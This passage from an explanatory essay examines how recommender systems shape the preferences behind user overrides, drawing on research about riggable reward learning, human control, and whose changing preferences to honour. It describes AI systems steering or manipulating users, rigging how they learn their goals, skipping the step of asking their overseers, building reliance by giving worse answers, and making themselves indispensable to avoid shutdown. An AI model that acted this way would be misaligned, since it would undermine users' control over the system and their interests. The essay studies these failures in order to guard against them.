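| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 (no override) | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.70 (no override) | 0% |

The drop at the end is sudden. At s = 0.75, an effortless override would still remove 44% of the squared loss, but the user doesn't override, so the feed stays at the setting chosen for engagement. A moderate shift and a small inconvenience can together do as much harm as a complete change of taste. If the inconvenience were reduced from 0.15 to 0.05, the user would keep overriding until s reached about 0.92. The platform can't distinguish this user's silence from that of someone who always wanted 0.7.

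*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a critique of the off-switch result, points out that the result assumes feedback is free. If each answer takes time and attention, a robot that asks before rinsing every plate is nearly useless, so its best policy weighs the user's time and attention against the information gained. With a recommender, the user does much of this weighing. A user whose preferences the recommender has shaped underestimates how much an override would benefit them, judged by their unshaped preferences.

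### How far exposure might move the ideal

Nobody has measured s for a real feed, but a simple model shows what it might depend on. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, simulate one reader of a news service. The reader's opinion lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes a position of either −1 or +1. After each recommendation,

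new opinion = α × prejudice + β × current opinion + γ × article's position

The prejudice is the reader's starting opinion and never changes. The three weights add up to 1. Readers are more likely to click on articles they agree with, so in this model a reader's opinion is also a preference about news. The recommender shows the position with the higher click rate so far 95% of the time, and the other position 5% of the time.

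In the long run, the reader's opinion settles around a weighted average of their prejudice and the articles' average position. The articles' weight in that average is γ/(α + γ), which corresponds to s. In several simulations α and γ are both 0.15, so the weight is one half. With α at 0.20 and γ at 0.10, it is one third.

Chance can also matter a lot in the model. For a reader with a mildly positive prejudice of 0.3, and with α and γ both at 0.15, articles chosen at random would leave the average opinion at 0.15. With the recommender, it settles near 0.6 if positive articles get the higher click rate and near −0.3 if negative ones do, and either outcome can happen to the same reader. If asked which articles they want more of, this reader would sincerely give opposite answers in the two cases.

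Influence stays partial here because the user's prejudice always keeps its weight. In the simple model by De Pasquale and colleagues, users have no fixed prejudice, and repeated recommendations push their opinions to an extreme. Whether s stays below 1 therefore depends on whether something keeps pulling the user back, which is settled by assumption in each model.

Under the equation used by Rossi and colleagues, the influence would also fade quickly. With β at 0.70, a reader who switched to random articles would lose, on average, 30% of the remaining shift with each article. The X experiment found no such return, either because real shifts last longer or because the accounts users followed sustained them.

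### Targets that the system can steer

A recommender that learns from overrides has an additional incentive to influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks a parent which to choose. Success as a banker is easier and scores 10, while success as a doctor scores 1.

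Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, meaning that the learner's behaviour can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals what that answer is. The process is then uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner's behaviour can't alter.

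A process can avoid being riggable and still be open to influence. For example, a chess program might be assigned its colour by a coin toss and have the goal of making that colour win. If it can swap the goals before the toss, so that it will aim for the other colour to win, it will do so, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Each goal still has a one-half chance of being selected, so the average doesn't change. A recommender could similarly move each user towards whatever was easiest to supply while leaving the overall mix of tastes unchanged, and an audit of average preferences would not detect this.

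Armstrong and colleagues also compare three instructions that tell an agent to pursue the goal written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence the goal. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the goal itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence the goal, because writing a message now doesn't change what would have been there without it.

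After months of recommendations, a user's override may reflect the recommender's influence as well as the user's own preferences. The preferences the user would have had without the recommender would be a sound target, but a platform can't observe them and would have to estimate them.

An agent that can rig how it learns its goal may also avoid asking what the goal is. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to walk to a parent to learn its goal, and both parents would have said "doctor". The agent went straight to the banker's money without asking either parent. It estimated the value of this at 4.9, still giving each career a 50% chance, but it scored −0.1 on the correct goal. An agent that used the parents' answer scored 0.9. A platform that makes the rejection button hard to find benefits in a similar way, whatever the reason for the design.

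According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. User overrides are such modifications, so a recommender that learns from them can hardly remain uninfluenceable. But riggable means only that steering is possible. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to steer may be present while myopic training keeps it hidden.

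Preventing rigging would not be enough to protect users. A comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, a forum discussion of these results, describes an agent whose goal is to maximise how much its teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still manipulate the teacher into smiling. A recommender that ignored every override and maximised clicks would also be unriggable, and could still reshape its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering don't carry over to user tampering. The section "Ways to keep an override independent of the recommender" covers remedies that change the training itself.

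### Influence on the decision to stop

Instead of protecting every preference, a designer could protect the one that matters most for control, the user's decision to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. For the user to be in control, the chatbot must not inappropriately influence their decision to disengage, and it must fully follow their instructions. Carey and Everitt turn this into three requirements:

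- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the user asks.
- **Vigilance:** the user asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse for them on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does not itself leave the user worse off on average.

A system that meets all three conditions provably does its user no harm on average. Caution is needed because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

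In these terms, the automatic resets in Meta's apps resembled a failure of obedience, and the loss of direct messages in the chronological feed resembled a failure of caution. Preferences shaped by the recommender raise a problem with vigilance, which no order to change the interface can fix.

Whether a user is vigilant depends on which values we judge them by. The user who came for cooking lessons and now enjoys quarrels lets the feed run. They are vigilant by their current values, which give them no reason to stop it, but not by their unshaped values, under which the feed is bad for them and they have failed to stop it.

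Carey and Everitt allow for changes of mind by asking whether a system would still serve users whose values changed. For instance, someone who disliked the chatbot might come to like it and stop asking it to shut down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing this test, provided the change leaves the user vigilant. But the test takes the new values as given, regardless of what caused them.

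They also acknowledge that a system could meet all three requirements and still influence the user's mood or preferences, if it did enough good that a vigilant user would let it continue. Their extreme example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Similarly, a recommender that offered good recipes and news from friends could shift a user's tastes without giving them enough reason to leave.

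In practice, checking for vigilance and caution requires knowing the user's true values, and a designer who knew those could serve them directly, with much less need for instructions. The requirements define control more precisely than the law does, but a platform can't tell from its engagement log whether they are met.

### Three ways an override can fail

A user whose preferences are intact may still never override the recommender. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later couldn't find the way alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

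In Oberman's model, reliance grows with use and fades with disuse, and people who rely on an adviser more also rate its answers more highly. An adviser trained on those ratings can therefore gain by giving slightly less useful answers that build reliance, if sessions are long enough. With one set of numbers, the best strategy never does this in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Asking users whether they approve would not expose the problem, because the strategy raises their approval. Something similar may happen to a viewer who lets the next video start out of habit.

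An override can also fail because the user aims it at a target the recommender has shaped, as with the choice of 0.4 in the illustration. Oberman distinguishes this case, "hands free and aim moved", from "goals intact and hands tied", and leaves it to future work.

Lastly, the old influence may persist after the override through stored data. Even if a user still wants what they always wanted and says so, the platform still has the follows and viewing history that built up earlier, as X did. Similarly, in Oberman's model, limiting the adviser's later influence doesn't recover what the person lost through past steering.

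Researchers could tell these failures apart by changing one thing at a time.

| What fails | What the user wants | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes no override | Much the same as before | Make the control effortless and see whether people start using it |
| The override aims at a shaped target | Something closer to what raises engagement | Randomly assign people to different feeds for months, then compare what they ask for |
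| Stored data carry the influence on | Possibly the same as before | Clear the new follows and history for some users and compare their feeds and satisfaction |

The failures can reinforce one another. In the illustration, a user at s = 0.75 does not override the recommender because their target has moved. Even if the control took no effort to use, they would make only a partial correction.

### What a partly shaped override is still worth

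Users learn from much besides their feeds, including books, colleagues and the experience of being tired after a late night of scrolling. Any of this can make them more likely to reject what is bad for them than what is good, which is enough to give an override some value. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

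gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the action's expected value and σ² is the variance of the robot's beliefs about that value. Responsiveness is the average rate at which the user's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that the user reverses the robot's best guess. If the robot has no idea whether the action is good or bad, μ is zero and any positive responsiveness makes waiting for the user worthwhile. If the robot is nearly certain either way, deferring to an erratic user does more harm than good. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

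This result is encouraging, but a preference shift pushes every override in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel out over many overrides as random mistakes tend to. A hundred slider settings from the user at s = 0.5 would average about 0.4, giving the recommender a precise estimate of the shaped preference and no sign that the unshaped one was 0.1.

Outside sources may not be fully independent of the recommender either. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a standard model of social influence in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the current opinions of the people around them. If a user's friends have the same kind of feed, their advice will partly repeat the feed's influence.

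A stronger reply is that influence is rarely total. At s = 0.25, a free override still removes 94% of the squared loss, so small shifts hardly weaken it. The experiments on real users don't estimate s, but they also suggest that a recommender is unlikely to completely determine what people want within a few weeks.

The value of an override also depends on who decides if the user doesn't. In the illustration, the owner's engagement target is 0.7. A user who overrides it will pick something closer to the unshaped ideal of 0.1, unless their own ideal has moved all the way to 0.7. An owner who sincerely aimed for the unshaped ideal could do better than the user. At s = 0.5, the owner's estimate would only have to be within 0.3 of that ideal.

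*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) supports this case for the owner in principle. When a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on a good estimate of their preferences can outperform one that follows every order. But this advantage depends on how accurate the robot's model of the person is, and a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less often than it should. A recommender that learns from engagement probably has this flaw, because its log records what people watched and not whether they regretted it. Its owner also earns money from the engagement that shifted the user's ideal. The owner therefore needs evidence from outside the log to overrule a user for the user's own good, and without it the user's 0.4 is the better guide.

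## Earlier, present, later or unshaped preferences

The user who sets a slider to 0.4 has made a mistake only if 0.1, the share they would have wanted without the recommender, is the right standard. That standard is open to challenge because it favours a hypothetical person over the one who has to live with the feed. Similar disputes arise even when nobody has influenced the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are overrides from the same person, and the assistant can't follow both.

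### A reward that can change

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one fixed reward. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of rewards, one for each state of mind the user might be in. The state of mind, θ, covers tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the user rates the system's behaviour. R(a; θ) is the score that a user in state θ gives to action a. An action can change θ as well as the user's circumstances.

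People can also rate things that happen to them in another state of mind. A sober person has views on how their friends should treat them after they get drunk, and those views may change once they are drunk. Each action therefore has a score under every θ, including those the user isn't in. If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward the user could come to have, the designer can adopt it. Otherwise, the situation is what Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide which θ's scores count.

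Engineers can choose, without noticing, which of a user's preferences to judge by. If they record a score at each moment and train a system to maximise the total, they have chosen to judge each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment. Engineers who use reinforcement learning to make a recommender maximise engagement make roughly this choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy content. If the recommender shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he goes back to disliking it. His scores for a single step, which we can think of as a day, are as follows.

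| Bob's state of mind | Score for being shown conspiracy content | Score for being left alone |
|---|---|---|
| His original self | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the recommender plans for ten days. It could leave Bob alone throughout or show him the content every day.

| Who judges | Left alone for ten days | Shown the content for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Bob on each day, as he is that day | 100 | 800 |
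| Bob's original self | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The top row follows a present-preference rule. Bob hates the first day, which scores −100, but enjoys the other nine, which score 100 each. A recommender that maximises this total will convert him. Over two days it would leave him alone, because that yields 20 and conversion yields 0. Over three or more days it would convert him.

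Under an initial-preference rule, the recommender uses the scores Bob gave at the start, so it never shows him the conspiracy content. But if a platform adopts this rule after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his "initial" scores are those in the bottom row, and the recommender shows him that content every day. If he returned to his old self, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that asking Bob for his preferences again at regular intervals may not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he will ask for more of the same. An override from Bob would have the same defect, because he would also be making it as a conspiracy theorist.

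Defenders of the present-preference rule might say that if Bob really dreaded conversion, his −100 should be much more negative when many days are at stake. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his scores too, and the two could keep raising the stakes indefinitely. The rule also requires 100 points from the unconverted Bob to be worth as much as 100 points from the conspiracy theorist, which is hard to establish.

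Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, or at least be unsure whether to. A rule based only on the scores and how actions change them has to treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a designer needs facts that the model leaves out, such as how the change came about or whether the person wants to be someone who likes exercise. Such a wish is a meta-preference, which "Preferences the user endorses and preferences with a sound history" covers.

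### Eight rules and three people

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which can serve as a rule about whose override to follow. Four of them differ only in the state of mind that judges each action. If a₀, a₁ and so on are the recommender's successive actions, and θ₀, θ₁ and so on are the user's states of mind when it takes them, the recommender maximises the expected value of one of these sums:

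Present self: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

Initial self: R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₀) + R(a₂; θ₀) + …

Final self: R(a₀; θ_end) + R(a₁; θ_end) + R(a₂; θ_end) + …

Self without the system: R(a₀; ν₀) + R(a₁; ν₁) + R(a₂; ν₂) + …

In the last line, ν₁ is the state of mind the user would have been in at that point if the system had done nothing. Nobody can be sure what that state would have been, so the full formula averages over the possibilities.

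The other four rules are variations. A recommender can serve the present self one step at a time, ignoring later steps. It can serve the present self over the long run, but only in ways that let the user's preferences develop as they would have without it. A designer can pick one state of mind as correct and always use the scores the user would give in that state. Or the recommender can act only when every self prefers the result to inaction.

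The table shows what each rule recommends for Bob, Diana and Derek, a reluctant poet discussed below. Bob starts as his original self, Diana starts tired, and Derek starts longing to write.

| Whose preference counts | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self, over the long run | Convert | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Present self, one step at a time | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
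| Final self | Convert | Nudge | Push into poetry, then stop at the end |
| Initial self | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Self without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Present self, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Every self | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| One chosen self | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

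The columns for Bob and Diana match because their numbers are the same. A designer could protect Bob and get Diana off the couch only by deciding case by case which self's preferences to follow. That works well when the right choice is clear. Kleinberg and colleagues do something similar when they count only system 2's preferences as the user's own. A social media platform would have to make such choices for every hobby, political view and travel interest that its feed might affect.

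These are toy examples with numbers picked by hand. They prove that each rule can fail or exclude almost everything, but they don't show how often that would happen on a real platform.

### The present self and the horizon

An ordinary override is closest to the rule that serves the present self one step at a time. The user rejects a video and the recommender complies. This suits everyday changes of mood, such as wanting comedy tonight and a documentary tomorrow, which a recommender shouldn't treat as corruption. The recommender also won't show Bob conspiracy videos while he dislikes them, but if anything else converts him, even by accident, it will show them to him from then on.

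A recommender that adds up the user's scores across all steps, using the preferences held at each step, can act against what the user prefers in every state. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the user in a normal state of mind scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the changed state, the scores are 25 and 20. The user prefers being left alone by the same margin in both states, but the recommender will keep influencing the user until the last step because the changed self scores both options higher.

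More generally, suppose the user has two possible states of mind and can move from the first to the second but not back, and the consequences of each action are certain. If the recommender can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough, because the recommender loses points only once but keeps gaining them afterward. Bob's change is reversible but works in much the same way. Converting him loses 110 points on the first day and gains 90 on each day that follows.

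A shorter horizon removes some of this influence, because the recommender may not have time to change the user or to benefit from the change afterwards. But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and later makes users trust the site less, so a recommender that counts only immediate clicks will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may stop. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make people addicted.

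A system's horizon is also not always clear. In 2016 YouTube ranked videos by how much watching they were likely to lead to in the whole session. Each choice was myopic in form, since the system picked whatever had the highest prediction. But if engineers repeatedly retrain the prediction model on the results, the system gradually approaches the policy that reinforcement learning would have found. Carroll and colleagues prove this for accurate predictions and an environment that doesn't change, but say that neither is likely in practice. Pinterest's rankers, which learn from what users do later in the session, have a similar structure.

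### The earlier self and the reluctant poet

Honouring the initial self protects someone the recommender has not yet changed. People also often ask for this when they set limits in advance, as Alice did. But honouring the initial self produces lock-in for someone whose preferences the recommender has already shaped.

The initial rule can also block changes that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that helps a human player in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. The player likes delivering soup and has no interest in handling onions, but would come to enjoy it with practice. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from picking up onions. Similarly, a recommender following this rule would have a reason to hide gardening content from someone who came for recipes, because they might come to like it.

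Serving the initial self can even push the user away from the initial preference. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, so an assistant gets him started. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. The assistant keeps him at it because only his initial preference counts under this rule. Carroll and colleagues point out that the −10 could be any number, so there is no limit to how miserable the rule could make someone.

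Derek's story is adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a book about rationality and personal identity. In the original, a man wanted above all to be a poet when he was young. He no longer wants to, although he still thinks poetry just as worthwhile. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems now.

Most people would say no, and one explanation is that many desires come with an unstated condition. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably mean that I want to swim if I still feel like it then. But the young man wanted to be a poet whether or not he went on wanting it, and his old desire still seems to give him no reason to become one now.

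Parfit uses past desires to argue against the self-interest theory, on which it is rational to do whatever would make your life as a whole go best. The theory's defenders say that it can't matter when in a life something happens, so we should care about next year as much as today. If a good life is one in which our desires are fulfilled, the same reasoning gives weight to past desires, but hardly anyone accepts that they should count. Once the defenders agree that past desires can be ignored, they can no longer say that time makes no difference.

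In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for the view that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Some readers think this view commits Parfit to saying that it doesn't matter how events after our deaths affect our desires, but Luper defends him, arguing that the inference rests on an ambiguity. If Luper's doubts about Parfit's case are right, there might still be some reason to honour an earlier override after the user has lost interest in it.

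Overrides differ in whether they should lapse when the user's desires change. Someone who mutes a tennis tournament to avoid spoilers wants the block only while they care about the result, but someone who blocks betting videos wants the block to hold even when they feel like betting. A platform could ask which kind of block the user wants. Parfit's view gives less support than it might seem to for lifting the second kind, since it concerns only desires that a person no longer cares about.

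### The later self and approval after the change

People often judge a choice better in hindsight. A listener who found opera tedious at twenty may be grateful at forty to whoever kept playing it, and a rule based on the user's final preferences would use the forty-year-old's judgement. But under this rule the recommender can also score well by changing the user into someone who approves of what it did. It converts Bob even if it has only one step, because Bob as a conspiracy theorist scores the conversion at 100, while Bob left alone scores being left alone at 10. It pushes Derek into poetry and lets him stop just before the end, so that he longs to be a poet again and approves when he looks back.

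Legal scholars and philosophers have debated the same problem for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, the nudge helps people act on clear preferences they already had. In the second, it helps them overcome a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with the outcome of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

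The same three situations arise with recommenders. A better search function helps people who know what they want, and a time limit helps people who scroll longer than they mean to. The user who came for cooking lessons and now enjoys quarrels is in the third situation, where the test fails.

The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein made the difficulty explicit in 2019. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates it with someone who prefers to stay childless but knows that, after adopting, they would love the child and prefer life as a parent. If a government nudged them into adopting, they would be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge would pass. But they would be glad only because the nudge had changed what they value, so their approval can't justify the nudge.

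Pettigrew also borrows a harsher case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't, but that is clearly a bad reason not to wait.

As in the off-switch game, we learn nothing from approval that would come either way, and Deborah would be glad whichever child she had. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) similarly point out that, with life-changing experiences in general, people may be happy with their choice either way, so the test gives no unique answer. They think some measure of how well people's lives go might settle such cases, though they see serious questions about whether the alternatives can be compared.

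Thaler and Sunstein's test has one safeguard, since it relies on what people would say with full information, plenty of time and no errors of reasoning. This might protect Bob, whose new state of mind presumably includes false beliefs. If he saw all the evidence, he might give them up and resent the recommender. But someone who has simply come to enjoy watching people quarrel has no false belief to correct, and would approve of their feed however long they reflected.

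### Changes that every self accepts

An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after. Bob's original self would refuse, and so would the person who prefers to stay childless. Carroll and colleagues extend the idea to every state of mind the user could reach. A policy passes if, for each such θ,

total score of the policy by θ ≥ total score of inaction by θ

Among the policies that pass, the recommender must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each favour their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck would be worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career. It doesn't have to weigh the cook's preferences against the teacher's, because each self compares the options only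 by its own preferences.

This condition leaves the system almost unable to act. In the cases of Bob, Diana and Derek, only inaction satisfies it. The condition also covers every state of mind that the system could bring about under some policy, whether or not it ever would. A recommender capable of turning a user into an extremist therefore needs the extremist's agreement to whatever it does instead. This means a system is allowed to do less for people the more ways it has of changing them. Where only inaction satisfies the condition, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

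Unanimity can also be too permissive. Pettigrew describes an unhappy parent, whose values run as follows.

| | Value of life without a child | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person wants to adopt and is afterwards glad they did. Yet becoming a parent has made life seem barely worth anything, and they would have been much better off staying childless with a slight regret. A nudge towards adopting passes a test of their preferences before and after. On these numbers, it would also pass the condition set by Carroll and colleagues, since each self prefers parenthood. Similarly, a person could at every stage prefer having their feed to going without it, while gradually enjoying everything less, including the feed.

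### Weighing past, present and future selves

To deal with such cases, Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) compares how much a person's different selves value the lives they lead. It treats the person as a collective whose members live at different times and have different values. The present self makes decisions on behalf of them all, much as the head of an organisation acts for its members. The present self should therefore rate each possible life by a weighted average of the values that the selves within that life would give it.

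Suppose the present self gives itself a weight of ¾ and its future self ¼. For the unhappy parent, the two options come to

adopt: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

stay childless: ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

so staying childless is better. A nudge is legitimate, on Pettigrew's proposal, if these weighted values favour it both before and after.

The same weights protect Bob. His original self scores a day of conspiracy content at −100 and his future self scores it at 100, which gives a weighted average of −50, against 10 for being left alone. But if conversion made him so enthusiastic that he scored it at 400, the weighted average would rise to 25, and the test he takes beforehand would favour conversion. A recommender could therefore pass the test by making the new preference strong enough.

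The same effect appears in Pettigrew's own example. A person who would be a happy parent values life with a child at 8 before adopting and 128 afterwards, and values staying childless at 12 throughout. With a weight of ¾ on the present self and ¼ on the future self, adopting is worth 38, and any weight above one thirtieth on the future self is enough to favour it. Pettigrew earlier used this story to show that Thaler and Sunstein's test is too lenient, but accepts that the nudge is legitimate when the weights favour adopting. Readers who first thought the nudge illegitimate may not be persuaded by the calculation.

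The weights are also largely up to the individual. Pettigrew thinks we normally owe every self some weight, though none to a self whose values we find morally abhorrent, and we may give less to one in whom we don't recognise ourselves. Bob might well discount a conspiracy-theorist self for either reason. A platform would have to find out how much he discounts it, and Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say about their future selves and at their past choices. He admits that many people have never settled on any weights. A recommender could also change the weights, for instance by making a user identify more with the person they are becoming.

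Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but raise two difficulties. Someone who resets the weights at each decision may be unable to stick to a plan. It is also unclear whether weights and values can be separated, since Bob's −100 presumably already includes what he thinks of being a contented conspiracy theorist. They report that Paul was not convinced. Paul thinks we have no rational basis for decisions that change who we are, and weights chosen by the present self don't obviously supply one.

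### The self without the system

The remaining approach is to judge by the user's unshaped preferences, as in the slider example. Unlike the initial rule, it allows for preferences that change as people grow older, make friends or change their minds for other reasons. But it doesn't let a recommender help people get further than they would have by themselves, which is why people go to a therapist or a teacher. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, who would have gone on longing to be a poet and so gets pushed into becoming one.

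A stricter version forbids the recommender from having any effect on how the user's preferences develop, and lets it serve the user's present preferences within that limit. This is ideal where recommendations don't affect the preferences in question. Elsewhere, it may permit only inaction, because almost any recommendation influences people a little.

Both versions need a definition of inaction, and so does the unanimity rule. In the model, inaction is a given, and when the recommender stops showing Bob conspiracies, he returns to his earlier preferences at the next step. Real platforms have no obvious equivalent, because a feed has to show something. Researchers have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, with other recommenders and with no platform at all, and in simulations also with random recommendations (see "Ways to keep an override independent of the recommender"). In Carroll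 and colleagues' clickbait example, inaction means showing ordinary news, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

For someone who has used feeds for years, the date from which we imagine the recommender absent also matters. Suppose a user joined eight years ago wanting quarrels to make up 10% of the feed and now wants 40%. If we imagine the recommender stopping today, the user's preference without it starts at 40%, and the rule protects a shaped preference from further change. A chronological feed would be a poor substitute for the recommender's absence in any case, because it would still depend on the accounts the user already follows.

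We could instead imagine that the recommender had never existed. Then we need to know what the user would have done with those eight years. They might have watched television and drifted to 0.2, or joined a rival platform and ended up at 0.5. Their friends might have had no feeds either, or might have had the same feeds as now and passed on some of the feeds' influence. Each assumption gives a different unshaped preference for the same person. Users who joined at thirteen don't even have adult tastes from before the platform to use as a rough guide.

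Experiments that randomly assign new users to different feeds can help narrow down what users would have preferred without the recommender's influence, but only for groups. The result would be an average difference between two particular feeds, and it might not hold for people who joined long ago or for any one person.

A user may have no definite unshaped preference. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, criticises Thaler and Sunstein for relying on people's "purified" preferences, meaning those they would have without flaws in their deliberation. Behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives, so it is unclear what the purified ranking would be. The same doubt applies to what someone would have wanted without a recommender. If they would have chosen an override of 0.1 from one menu and 0.3 from another,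 their unshaped preference is at best a range. An override of 0.4 lies outside that range, so it could count as shaped even though no single figure is correct. An override of 0.25 lies inside it, so the figure alone could not show that the recommender had misled the user.

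## Preferences the user endorses and preferences with a sound history

If no moment in a user's life settles which preference to honour, a designer could instead ask whether the user endorses the preference and whether they acquired it in an acceptable way. A preference that the recommender has shaped can meet either standard.

Suppose one user joined a video service for cooking lessons and now loves watching people quarrel. When the service offers a calmer feed, this user tries it for an evening and then switches it off. Another user came for recipes, watched a recommended video on garden design, and five years later spends most weekends gardening. The recommender shaped both preferences, since neither user would have theirs without it. Most people would happily honour the gardener's preference but hesitate over the quarrel viewer's.

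### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about desires. Wanting another video is a first-order desire, and wishing that quarrels didn't appeal to you is a second-order desire. He gave most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to move them to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), he also held that an action is free only if the person identifies "wholeheartedly" with the desire behind it.

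Frankfurt's best-known case is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants to stay off it, and wants the second desire to win. If the craving wins, he acts on a desire he has rejected. Frankfurt contrasts people who have second-order volitions with "wantons", who don't care which desire moves them, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains.

An engagement log records which desire the user acted on, but not whether the user wanted that desire to prevail. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders therefore frustrate second-order desires by design, and that a platform would have to ask users about those desires to serve them.

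Second-order desires are about a person's other desires, whereas system 2's preferences in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues are about how to spend time. A person can regret a late night spent on quarrels without minding that they enjoy them, or can dislike enjoying them even when it does them no harm.

Many people want to change their behaviour. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, 78% of participants set binding limits on their screen time and kept using them into the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Brown compares them to Frankfurt's addict. But the limits applied to the amount of use, and someone can want to spend less time on an app while being happy with their taste in videos.

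### Learning meta-preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes that recommenders learn users' meta-preferences, which are their views of their own preferences. A meta-preference can be for or against a preference, which gives four combinations.

| | The person likes the thing | The person dislikes the thing |
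|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone has a guilty pleasure if they enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and a guilty hatred if they dislike exercise but wish they didn't. A recommender that has data only on first-order preferences would offer the film and drop the exercise videos, and in both cases the person might wish it had done the opposite.

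People can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it, so Ashton and Franklin separate a person's attitude to a present preference from what they would like to prefer in future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them because so many dishes contain them. A food recommender that respected only the present dislike would never help with this, and Ashton and Franklin count trapping someone in an unwanted preference as a harm.

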